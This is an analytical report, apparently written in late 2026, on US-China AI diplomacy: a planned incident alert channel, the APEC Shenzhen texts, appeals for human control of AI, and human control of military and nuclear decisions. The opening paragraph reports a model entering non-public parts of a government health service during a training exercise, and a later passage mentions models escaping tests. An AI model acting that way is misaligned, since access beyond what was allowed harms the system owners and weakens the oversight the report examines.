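A recent case shows why the definition matters. The American company OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) mentioned the case alongside the planned channel. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, a rule based on damage would probably not have required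 a warning, but a rule based on unauthorised entry would have. Under either rule, the ministry's technicians might have seen the event as an American intrusion.

The governments would then have to decide who contacts whom. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found no obvious counterparts. Many Chinese bodies have a stake in AI, including the internet regulator, the planning agency, the army and the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs and state security, but Beijing has not clearly empowered any body to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. The process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it.

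Private companies make this harder than it was with missiles. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but it may not know that a company's model has escaped from a test until the company reports it. Al-Sayed noted that some recent breaches became public only because companies disclosed them. She argued that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. "Pointless" seems too strong, because a government that did learn of an incident could still warn the other. But she identifies a gap that no agreement between Washington and Beijing can close, because each government would have to make its own companies report incidents.

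A time limit raises a similar problem. The security experts quoted in September had minutes in mind. Bessent said that either government should be able to alert the other swiftly, but neither has published a deadline. The 24-hour notice for missiles works because governments plan their launches, whereas AI incidents are unplanned. Al-Sayed noted that some of the breaches came to light months after they happened. A deadline would therefore have to run from when a company or agency discovered the problem, and it would help only if discovery was quick.

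The governments would also have to agree on what to disclose. A useful warning would identify the system, what it had accessed and whether it was still running. But those details might reveal a weakness in the sender's defences or an ability that its laboratories had kept secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. He warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

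That distrust would affect how an official read any message that did arrive. If an AI system broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington reported an accident, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes's summary, that the two countries share neither criteria for giving notice nor an understanding of how to respond. In his view, one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

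By the eve of the Shenzhen summit, neither government had published a reporting threshold, the offices responsible, a deadline, rules on disclosure or the steps to take after an alert. The public knew only that the channel would connect the two governments directly and carry warnings about serious incidents. Some of the procedures may exist in confidential form, as technical details of secure communications often do, but companies would need to be told the reporting threshold in order to follow it.

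### Whether an unfinished channel is worth having

Lonergan compared the arrangements to confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals take to be more open with each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thought it a mistake to judge the arrangements as arms control, because they include no way to enforce or verify them. As confidence-building measures, regular talks have some value even if neither government makes concessions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was more hopeful, and told the Associated Press that an AI notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

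Al-Sayed saw a more practical benefit. The nuclear centres exchange short messages in fixed formats, and drafting similar formats for AI would make officials work out technical and organisational questions they have so far left open. She thought this could lead to wider domestic and international rules.

These arguments are strongest for accidents that both governments want to contain. If an AI agent from an American laboratory entered a Chinese network by mistake, the United States would have good reason to tell China quickly, and China would have good reason to listen. The arguments are much weaker for deliberate operations, which neither government would report, and for slow failures that nobody notices. The channel would help the two governments deal with each other after humans had lost control of an AI system, but it does nothing to prevent that loss of control.

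### From the summit to November

After the visit, on 28 September, Beijing called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry announced ten outcomes from the trade consultations. One was an arrangement for the AI dialogue, which *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) lists beside tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports. This again tied the AI dialogue to trade, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could delay it.

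Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plans on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to exchange ideas on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The phrase is close to Xi's, and Bessent used it nine days before Xi repeated his appeal to Trump. But Bessent was describing a topic for sharing good practice and did not propose a commitment. China's public summary of the dialogue did not include pre-release testing or human judgment over AI.

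China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, he called on both countries to carry out what their leaders had agreed and to expand cooperation in trade, science and technology, and cultural exchange. The report's specific plans for AI, an alert channel and an exchange of testing standards, come from Bessent's speech.

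As of 17 November, the day before the APEC leaders gathered, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange. Al-Sayed wrote on 18 November that the channel still needed a mechanism to make it a reality, and that the presidents might discuss one in Shenzhen.

Whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described their understanding on military decisions, according to a Reuters report in Navy Times. The governments could count that conversation as the exchange, especially since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. That would be a generous reading, because the presidents had about an hour to discuss the whole relationship, which left little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

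By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, named the officials who took part in one, or said that the incident channel was working. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen recorded no progress on the channel. The two presidents' next opportunity to report progress is the G20 summit in Miami.

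## What Xi proposed to APEC and why Trump objected to global rules

Chinese officials also appealed to the whole Asia-Pacific region on AI, but when Xi addressed the region he talked mainly about growth. He did not use the phrase "under human control" in the AI passages of either of his two APEC speeches, and did not ask for new limits on the technology. Trump told APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States would not allow regulation that stifled AI. That evening the leaders adopted two texts that avoided the dispute, partly by hardly mentioning AI by name.

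### Chen Xu's claim of consensus

Chen Xu chaired APEC's senior officials' meetings in 2026 and had been China's ambassador to the UN until 2025. On 17 November he told reporters in Shenzhen that APEC members had discussed AI in depth and reached an important consensus on it, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He added that they had for the first time discussed the role of data in AI's growth.

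Stan (2026) noted in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that Chen did not explain what members had agreed. The headline reports a consensus, but Chen is quoted as saying only that the parties "engaged in in-depth discussions" on subjects including "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI".

Chen may have been thinking of the Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region, which an APEC forum in Chengdu issued on 24 July. Its four priorities are secure development and deployment, responsible adoption, good conditions for innovation, and broad cooperation (APEC, 2026). Chen's two phrases closely match the first two, especially since Chinese has one word, 安全, for both "safe" and "secure".

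Safety was a secondary subject in Chengdu. According to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026), participants thought the next challenge was bringing AI into businesses and communities rather than building more powerful models. They discussed health care in smaller cities, traffic management and cross-border payments for small firms. They also asked AI developers to be more transparent and called for "interoperable" governance, which would let each economy keep its own rules as long as these worked with the others. Officials also encouraged support for open-source models and planned further policy dialogues, according to a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP. APEC's announcement does not list the governments that took part, so it is unclear whether an American official endorsed the statement.

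### Xi's two speeches

Xi addressed business leaders at the APEC CEO Summit on 18 November. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he discusses AI under innovation, the third of his four ways to make the region prosperous. Two of the passage's five sentences mention AI. In one, Xi celebrates the region's many start-ups and AI models. He was crediting APEC's members as a whole, though news reports that quoted only part of the sentence could make it sound like praise for Chinese industry. In the other, he asks for partnerships in science and technology and for members to "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and AI".

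Later in the speech, Xi described China to foreign companies as a "super-sized innovation testing ground", citing factory and farm robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery. He presented the testing as a business opportunity and did not discuss the safety questions that several of these technologies raise, such as the risk of driverless cars injuring people. When he spoke of security near the beginning of the speech, he meant peace between countries.

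The next morning, as chair of the leaders' meeting, Xi set out four "pillars" of an Asia-Pacific community. AI came under the third, innovation, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026). He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and asked members to:

- build more digital infrastructure;
- improve how they govern and share data;
- make data flow across borders efficiently and securely;
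- create an open ecosystem for innovation;
- encourage "the broad application of AI".

Only the item about data bears on safety, and in it Xi asked for secure transfers, not secure AI models. He also called for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation on innovation, probably referring to American restrictions on technology exports.

Xi promised money and institutions in line with the same priorities. Xinhua's *Xi announces measures to consistently support Asia-Pacific cooperation* (2026) listed US$20 million for APEC's practical cooperation, a research centre in Shenzhen, and new institutions for digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and smaller businesses. None of these is for testing AI systems or responding to AI accidents.

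Xi was more cautious in Shenzhen than he had been at APEC a year earlier. He proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in his closing remarks at the 2025 summit in Gyeongju (Business Recorder, 2025), but did not mention it in the AI passage of either Shenzhen speech. He also left out the early-warning systems and safety laws he had asked governments for in Shanghai in July.

Xi's role as host may explain the omissions. China wanted an ambitious final text, and the United States could block one. Agreement would have been harder if Xi had promoted a Chinese-led organisation that American officials had considered asking their partners to avoid. APEC is also mainly an economic forum, and Xi spoke first to executives. The public speeches are weak evidence that China used the summit to campaign for AI safety. Xi's sentence about human control comes from his separate talks with Trump.

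### Trump's objection

Trump addressed the leaders' plenary session on 19 November and used the term "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) took his words from the White House press pool, a small group of journalists who share their notes with other media. "It's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," Trump said, adding that "we have to be very careful" in managing them. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it.

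Trump said he was proud that America led the world in AI, which he called the biggest technological transformation since the industrial revolution, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). His argument seems to be that AI's benefits are enormous and its harms few, so rules that slow development would do more harm than good and would hurt the leading country most. He also said that people had to watch the technology.

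Trump's view that AI is "almost completely good" does not by itself justify opposing robust regulation in any form. A technology can do much more good than harm and still need strict rules for its rare failures, as aviation does. Trump accepted that someone must manage the "bad elements", but he did not say what they were or who would manage them without rules. IANS noted that the pool's excerpts contained no new executive action, legislative proposal or specific rule that he wanted to withdraw.

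News organisations also disagreed about one important word. IANS and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that Trump opposed "robust" regulation. Anadolu Ajansı, Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) and the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which cited the American broadcaster CBS News, reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The two words sound somewhat alike, so one version may be a mishearing.

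If Trump said "globalist", he was mainly objecting to international rules and could still have accepted strict American ones, whereas "robust" would mean he was rejecting strong regulation anywhere, including at home. "Globalist" fits better with the administration's earlier language, since his science adviser had rejected a "globalist scheme of control" in September. But in both versions, the second half of the sentence covers any attempt to control and stifle the technology.

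Trump objected to global rules on AI but not to his own government's control over who may use American technology. Business Standard noted that he spoke days after the United States had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. His defense of companies' freedom to develop AI did not include a promise that every country could buy their products.

No other leader appears to have answered Trump publicly at the session. Besides Trump and Xi, IANS mentioned only one speaker on AI, the head of the International Monetary Fund, whose economic overview touched on the technology's impact. The text the other governments adopted that evening is the best guide to what they would accept.

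### What the leaders adopted

APEC has produced several texts on AI since 2025, and the leaders themselves adopted three of those below.

| Text | Who adopted it | Main subject | Did the United States join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) | Leaders, Gyeongju, 2025 | Innovation, skills and responsible AI | Yes, by consensus |
| Statement on Promoting AI Development | High-Level Forum on AI, Chengdu, July 2026 | Secure development and wider adoption | Unclear |
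| Shenzhen Outlook | Leaders, 19 November 2026 | The whole APEC agenda, with a section on innovation | Yes, by consensus |
| Statement on employment and prosperity | Leaders, 19 November 2026 | Jobs and skills | Yes, by consensus |

The United States could have blocked any of the leaders' texts, but endorsing them committed it to little. In the *2026 APEC Leaders’ Shenzhen Outlook* (APEC, 2026), the leaders reaffirmed that the forum works by "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles".

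The Outlook's innovation section is mostly about growth. The leaders said they would support new technologies "across all sectors of the economy", keep investing in infrastructure and help small businesses get digital tools. They favoured "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches", which suits American policy. They also favoured cooperation on cross-border data, which Xi had requested that morning, and recognised the importance of intellectual property in developing new technologies.

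On safety, the leaders encouraged governments to address data breaches, online scams and "deliberate misuse" of technology for malicious purposes, all cases in which people cause the harm or fail to protect information. The innovation section does not cover AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, and it does not mention human control. The leaders promised to support "human-centric innovation", but technology can be human-centric without being under human control. A medical program, for example, could serve patients' needs without giving a doctor any way to overrule it.

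The employment statement is narrower. The leaders' meeting adopted it on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). In the English text (APEC, 2026), leaders promised to protect workers' rights and expand retraining, and they encouraged employment services to use new technology to match people with jobs. They discussed only one kind of safety, occupational safety and health.

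This statement does at least provide for follow-up. In the Chinese text that Xinhua published on 20 November, leaders gave the work to APEC's human resources group and other working groups. Senior officials will report progress in their annual review of economic and technical cooperation. The leaders set no targets, so a government could report a few training courses as progress.

In both texts, the leaders wrote almost entirely about "digital and emerging technologies". The Outlook's innovation section and the whole employment statement mention AI only in the title of the *APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative* (APEC, 2025). This was a change for APEC, since the 2025 initiative was openly about AI and ministers used the term in the title of APEC's *Digital and AI Ministerial Statement* (2026).

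The most likely explanation for the wording is that the United States had changed its term for AI to "super intelligence". The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" let both governments sign without accepting each other's term. Awkward phrases such as "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge" also suggest that drafters replaced "AI" throughout an earlier version. APEC does not appear to have explained the wording, so this is an inference.

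The result fell well short of the headlines about Chen's announcement. If members had reached a consensus on safe AI, the visible part consisted of support for "responsible approaches", praise for an existing initiative and encouragement to deal with scams, breaches and misuse.

### Whether Xi proposed what Trump rejects

Xi proposed nothing in the AI passages of his APEC speeches that amounts to the regulation Trump rejected. He did not ask for a global regulator, a licence for powerful models, a limit on their abilities or a pause in development. The additional infrastructure and wider use of AI he called for would help American companies sell their products. Better "data governance" might involve new rules, but Xi wanted them to make data flow more easily. The leaders, including Trump, endorsed similar cooperation in the Outlook.

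Xi's wider programme comes closer to what Trump objected to. Trump's objection would cover the national safety laws Xi had called for in Shanghai if Trump meant "robust" regulation, and the common system of governance if he meant "globalist" regulation. But China has not proposed an international body that could inspect or punish American laboratories, and the United States is not among the known members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

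Trump did not name China or any proposal in the remarks IANS reported, so reading them as a reply to Xi means assuming a motive. He may also have had other targets, such as the American AI executives who had called for slower development that autumn.

The two presidents also meant different things by "control", with Trump objecting to governments controlling an industry and Xi referring to people controlling machines. Trump would have no reason to object if a company voluntarily kept its models under human control. The positions conflict when a company does not do so, or when a government wants proof that it has. Trump's objection probably would not apply to Bessent's plan to compare how the two countries test models before release, since that is an exchange of methods, but it might apply to a rule that kept a model off the market until it had passed such a test.

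## The 19 November readout and the Chinese embassy's statement

Xi's appeal to Trump in Shenzhen is a single sentence in China's account of their talks. The foreign ministry's full English translation appears in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In that sentence, Xi asks for closer communication and coordination between the two countries, for steps against AI's security risks, and for AI to be "always under human control". It is the last of his remarks in the text, after those on Taiwan, trade, drugs, migration and online fraud.

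The text is not a transcript. The ministry puts neither president's words in quotation marks, and it switches between reported speech and the first person, so that "President Xi pointed out that" leads into "President Trump and I". The sentence on AI, 37 characters long in Chinese, is the text's only record of whatever Xi said on the subject in about an hour of talks.

The Chinese text also came out quickly. One copy of Xinhua's Chinese report is timestamped 16:20, four minutes after Xi, Trump and Putin began their meeting. Officials probably drafted much of it in advance. If so, the readout is a better guide to what Xi planned to say than to how the conversation went.

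### What the Chinese original leaves open

The sentence opens with 中美应当加强沟通和协调, "China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination". Between two presidents, 应当 ("should") is a request, although in a Chinese statute it imposes a duty. "Coordination" (协调) goes further than communication because it means that each government adjusts its actions to fit the other's. Xi does not say which actions he has in mind.

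He then asks the two countries to 防范人工智能安全风险, "guard against AI 安全 risks". As in Chen Xu's remarks to APEC, 安全 here can mean either "safety" or "security", which English-speaking specialists usually treat as separate problems. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's records while trying to tidy them up would be an example of a safety failure. Security failures include someone stealing a copy of a powerful model, or a criminal using one to break into a bank.

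Official translators use both "safe" and "security". In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that China puts equal emphasis on "development and security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Both words almost certainly translate 安全, so the English phrase "security risks" does not show that Xi was thinking only of hackers and spies.

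The last clause is 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". As in the 2023 Initiative, the controller is humankind in general. Xi does not specify whose AI he means. Each government could be responsible for its own companies and armed forces, which would require little cooperation. The two governments could also act jointly, or even try to keep other countries' AI under control. He does not limit the clause to weapons or the most advanced systems, so it covers a customer-service chatbot as well as a missile's guidance software.

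Chinese can place clauses like these side by side without a connecting word, so the original allows two readings. The ministry's translators kept them as parallel tasks, which means China could keep its own AI under control whatever Washington did. Xinhua's translators made the first a means to the others, with the two countries coordinating "to guard against" the risks and ensure control. In that version, the two countries achieve control by working together.

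### How the published versions differ

Chinese state outlets and the ministry released the account in several forms within a few hours.

| Version | Time shown | Risks named in Xi's sentence | Trump on super intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Chinese | 16:20 | 安全 risks | Included |
| Foreign ministry, English | 18:00 | "Security risks" | Included |
| Xinhua, English, on the State Council's website | 18:51 | "Safety risks" | Left out |
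| Xinhua, Russian | 19:13 | AI left out entirely | Left out |
| Xinhua, English, on its own website | 19:35 | "Security risks" | Included |

The change from "safety" to "security" is probably not significant. The earlier wording appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), as carried by China's cabinet, the State Council. In the later version, Xinhua also replaced a "new positioning" of the relationship with a "new vision", and "major disruptions" over Taiwan with "major setbacks". All the new wordings match the ministry's translation. The most likely explanation is that Xinhua's editors corrected a hurried translation against the official one.

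Short accounts can leave out topics that the presidents discussed. Xinhua's Russian service kept Trump's sentence on "Taiwan independence" but dropped AI, so someone who read only that version would conclude that the presidents had not discussed AI. The full readout is also incomplete. It ends by mentioning "regional and international issues of mutual interest" without naming any of them.

### Trump's words and the American accounts

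In its document, the ministry translated Trump's "super intelligence" literally, as 超级智能, and kept the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, in Xi's remarks.

Trump listed AI beside farm products and energy, which the United States wants to sell to China, so he may have had business in mind at least as much as safety. Xi asked for coordination against risks, while Trump asked for cooperation in a field of trade or technology, so both could support "working together on AI" and expect different things from it.

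The American record of the talks is less detailed. The White House's *ICYMI* ("in case you missed it", 2026), released on 19 November, lists super intelligence among its subjects. But it promotes a live Fox News interview that Trump gave from Shenzhen the night before, so it is not an account of what he and Xi agreed. Bessent described a military understanding on television a day later.

BigGo Finance, a site that aggregates financial news, made a bolder claim within hours of the meeting. Its article *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. It also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a definition.

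Trump's reported comment is plausible and would confirm from the American side that the subject came up. The agreement on guardrails is harder to believe, because the ministry didn't list one and EconoTimes noted that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had accepted. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose summary of Xi's appeal or of the understanding that Bessent described. The agreement is best treated as unconfirmed unless one of the governments publishes a text.

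### The Washington embassy's appeal

The appeal attributed to the Chinese embassy in Washington on 19 November was probably not a separate statement. The phrase credited to the embassy, "strengthen communication and coordination", appears word for word in the ministry's readout. No embassy text with its own wording, author or time of release has been found, so outsiders know of the appeal only second-hand.

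Chinese embassies often republish the ministry's news. The embassy in Sierra Leone, for example, posted the whole readout under "China News" and added nothing about AI. The Washington embassy may have done the same, posted Xi's sentence on social media, or used it to answer a reporter. If the wording of the Washington embassy's statement came from the readout, the embassy was passing on Xi's words after the talks, and its appeal should not count as a second Chinese initiative that day.

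The ambassador, Xie Feng, had gone further in an interview that *Newsweek* published on 30 September. He urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called the technology a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation". He also said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

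Brakes are a more concrete image than control, since a brake slows or stops something already moving. In AI, that might mean a way to shut down a system that misbehaves, or an agreement to delay a model that fails a safety test. Xie did not say which he meant or who would apply the brake. Still, his interview is better evidence of what the embassy itself wanted to tell Americans than a sentence the embassy may only have copied from Beijing.

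### What changed between September and November

Xi spoke at both the arrival ceremony and the talks at the White House on 24 September. At the ceremony he said that competition "should be a healthy one and should be kept within bounds", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (2026). It is unclear where he made the remark about human control. Lonergan quoted it from China's readout of the talks, but a Nikkei headline in ChinaTechNews' *Trump-Xi summit live* (2026) pairs it with his call for limits on rivalry, which suggests he made it in the arrival speech. He may have said it on both occasions, so the table below treats the ceremony and the talks as one event.

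| Speaker and date | Risks named | Action asked for | Shared benefits | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, 15 September | "Inherent and secondary risks", misuse, AI "getting out of control" | Stronger safeguards and a global system of governance | Yes | Wants AI to be "controllable" |
| Xi at the White House, 24 September | Misuse and abuse | Continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse | Yes | Yes |
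| Xie Feng, published 30 September | Misuse and abuse, an arms race | Joint guardrails and brakes | Yes | None reported |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | "Security risks" | Strengthen communication and coordination | No | Yes |

By November, Xi was describing the danger more broadly. In September, *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi had told Trump their countries could jointly prevent people from misusing and abusing AI. The 安全 risks in Xi's November sentence also include accidents and malfunctions where nobody intends harm. This brings the sentence closer to what Guo said on 15 September, when asked about American technology leaders who wanted to slow AI development.

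The action Xi called for became less specific. In September he referred to an existing dialogue between the governments. In November he asked for better communication and coordination but did not name the dialogue, although its next exchange was due that month. Elsewhere in the readout he said that "communication between our teams should also keep pace". These teams could include the officials working on AI, but he could equally have meant those negotiating over tariffs.

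The ministry's account of Xi's remarks also dropped any mention of AI's benefits. Xi told APEC leaders the same day that AI was an engine of growth, so he had not become more pessimistic. The ministry may have had room for only one sentence on the subject, and Trump's call for cooperation already covered the positive side.

Xi kept the appeal for human control in a much shorter passage, repeating it to the same listener eight weeks later, so it was probably a settled part of China's message. But the ministry's wording is poor evidence of anything finer, such as whether Xi had grown more worried about accidents than about crime.

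### What the November texts omit

None of the Chinese versions defines human control, and a definition would matter even in ordinary cases. Suppose a company lets an AI agent repair its software overnight, and an engineer who could have stopped it at any time sleeps through the work and reads a summary in the morning. The agent was under human control if that only means a human could intervene, but not if it means someone must be watching. Most AI agents now in use would meet the first standard, while many companies would have to change how they work to meet the second.

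Xi also named no mechanism, though the incident channel agreed in September would have been the obvious one to mention. The narrower understanding on weapons did not specify one either. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The appeal also sets no deadline. The word "always" (始终) implies that control should already exist and never lapse, so it gives officials no date by which to act. A deadline could have been modest, such as a month to name the offices that would exchange warnings.

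The hardest of the missing pieces is a way for each country to verify that the other is keeping its word. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a laboratory can switch off its newest model. Inspectors might need access to the model, records of its tests and the people who run it. Companies guard all of these as trade secrets, and both governments would worry about espionage.

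The September lists show that the two governments publish details when they have settled them, so the lack of anything similar on 19 November suggests that the presidents had not agreed on new arrangements for civilian AI, or at least none they were ready to announce. However, a readout is a poor place for such details, and leaders often agree on a general aim and leave the rest to officials.

### The action plan for the whole relationship

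The readout's one new agreement is broader than AI. The two sides agreed to "formulate an action plan" (制定行动计划) for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, and to carry out the presidents' earlier understandings. In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means a balance in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Here the phrase covers the relationship as a whole, including trade, fentanyl and online fraud.

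As of 19 November, the presidents had agreed only to draw up the plan. The readout does not give the plan's contents, authors or completion date, and there has been no public confirmation that it will include AI.

The plan will probably mention AI, because it is supposed to implement what the presidents have already agreed, including the AI dialogue and the incident channel. AI has also been linked to the wider relationship since May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the Beijing meeting both with promoting the new description of the relationship and with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

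Guo made the connection more directly on 28 September, when he described AI talks with Washington as part of building the "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's Japanese report of his press conference. The action plan is meant to serve that relationship, so it would be odd for Chinese drafters to leave the dialogue out.

The plan is less likely to include human control, since Xi's sentence was only a Chinese proposal. American negotiators could agree to list the dates of future AI talks without agreeing to keep all AI under human control, particularly if nobody had defined the phrase. They might accept human control for military decisions alone, which is how Bessent described the understanding reached in Shenzhen.

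## Human control of weapons, from the 2024 nuclear statement to Shenzhen

Two years before the Shenzhen summit, at another APEC meeting, Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' most specific joint statement about what humans must control. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks is right, Xi and Trump extended the idea to military action in general. But Bessent described their understanding in much looser words, and China has not confirmed it.

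### The Lima statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* quoted the White House summary, in which both presidents endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly, much as China had asked in its 2023 Initiative. China's readout appears to have contained matching language.

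American officials had wanted such a commitment for some time. In GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, Tarun Chhabra, then director of technology at the US National Security Council, said that autonomous systems should be kept away from launch decisions and that every country should commit to that. China had avoided saying so directly. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described the Lima agreement as the first of its kind between the two powers, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks.

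The sentence covers only the decision. An AI system could combine satellite and radar data and warn a president that missiles are almost certainly on their way, with ten minutes to respond. Because the president would still decide, both governments could say they had kept their word, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to check it. The Pentagon had gone further in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision, which would include the warning.

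Biden and Xi's statement also did not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces or their command networks. The two leaders set up no inspections or follow-up body, and the statement did not bind Russia or any other nuclear power.

### Whether the two governments have reaffirmed it

Xi and Trump do not appear to have repeated the Lima sentence in public. Little further cooperation had followed it by May 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Before that month's Beijing summit, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the presidents might discuss the 2024 understanding in more detail. The lists of results both governments published in September did not mention it.

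Xi, Trump and Putin missed an obvious opportunity in Shenzhen when they left human control of launch decisions out of their joint statement. They did declare that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The five permanent members of the UN Security Council had used the same sentence in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). The three leaders also promised talks on nuclear risk, which could still take up the Lima principle, this time with Russia present.

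American policy has changed since Lima. In October 2024 Biden had signed a national security memorandum that, according to GZERO Media, prohibited using AI to bypass the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced it with one telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). It is unclear whether the new memorandum keeps the nuclear rule. However, a defence law of December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A memorandum cannot repeal a law, so the United States still has a public policy close to what Biden agreed with Xi.

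### What Bessent said the presidents agreed

Bessent worded the Shenzhen understanding three different ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

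These would make three different rules. The rule about "any military decisions" is the broadest and would cover even software that schedules truck repairs, but it requires only that a human be "involved". The rule about "major military actions" forbids AI to act alone, but only when the stakes are high. The last applies to the launch of an operation, so a commander could order an attack and then let AI choose every target.

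"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used, because a person can be involved in a decision without being able to stop it. In Bessent's first version, AI makes the decision and a human takes some part, whereas in Lima the two leaders reserved the decision for humans. He may have been speaking loosely on television, but there is no published text to check his wording against.

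Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, but as treasury secretary he has no authority over the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said in May that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to keep discussing whether to set joint guardrails on AI. He spoke in an interview of a "competing tension" between guardrails and the American wish to keep an advantage (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an order carrying out what Bessent announced in November.

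### Three decisions in a war at sea

Bessent's account leaves much open, as a hypothetical war between two navies shows. Suppose that in a single night one side considers a nuclear strike, bombs targets that AI software chose, and sends drones to hunt for enemy radar.

| Decision | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | A human must control the decision | A human must be involved |
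| Approving an AI-generated target in seconds | Not covered | Apparently allowed |
| A drone picking its own target | Not covered | Depends on what "involved" and "major" mean |

A nuclear strike would be a major military action by any definition, so AI could not order one alone under either understanding.

For the bombing, suppose the software draws up a list of 300 buildings and an officer spends ten seconds on each. She approves every strike and finishes in 50 minutes. A human was involved in each decision and launched the operation, so her side has complied with all three versions of Bessent's account. Ten seconds is enough to see whether a building is on a list of known hospitals, but not to examine why the software classified it as an enemy command post. If the software is wrong about one building in 20, the list contains 15 mistakes, and an officer who catches five of them still approves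 ten strikes on the wrong buildings.

A rule could prevent some of this by setting a minimum time for review or requiring the officer to see the evidence behind each recommendation. Bessent mentioned neither requirement. AsiaOne's report refers to "other safeguards" alongside human involvement but does not name them.

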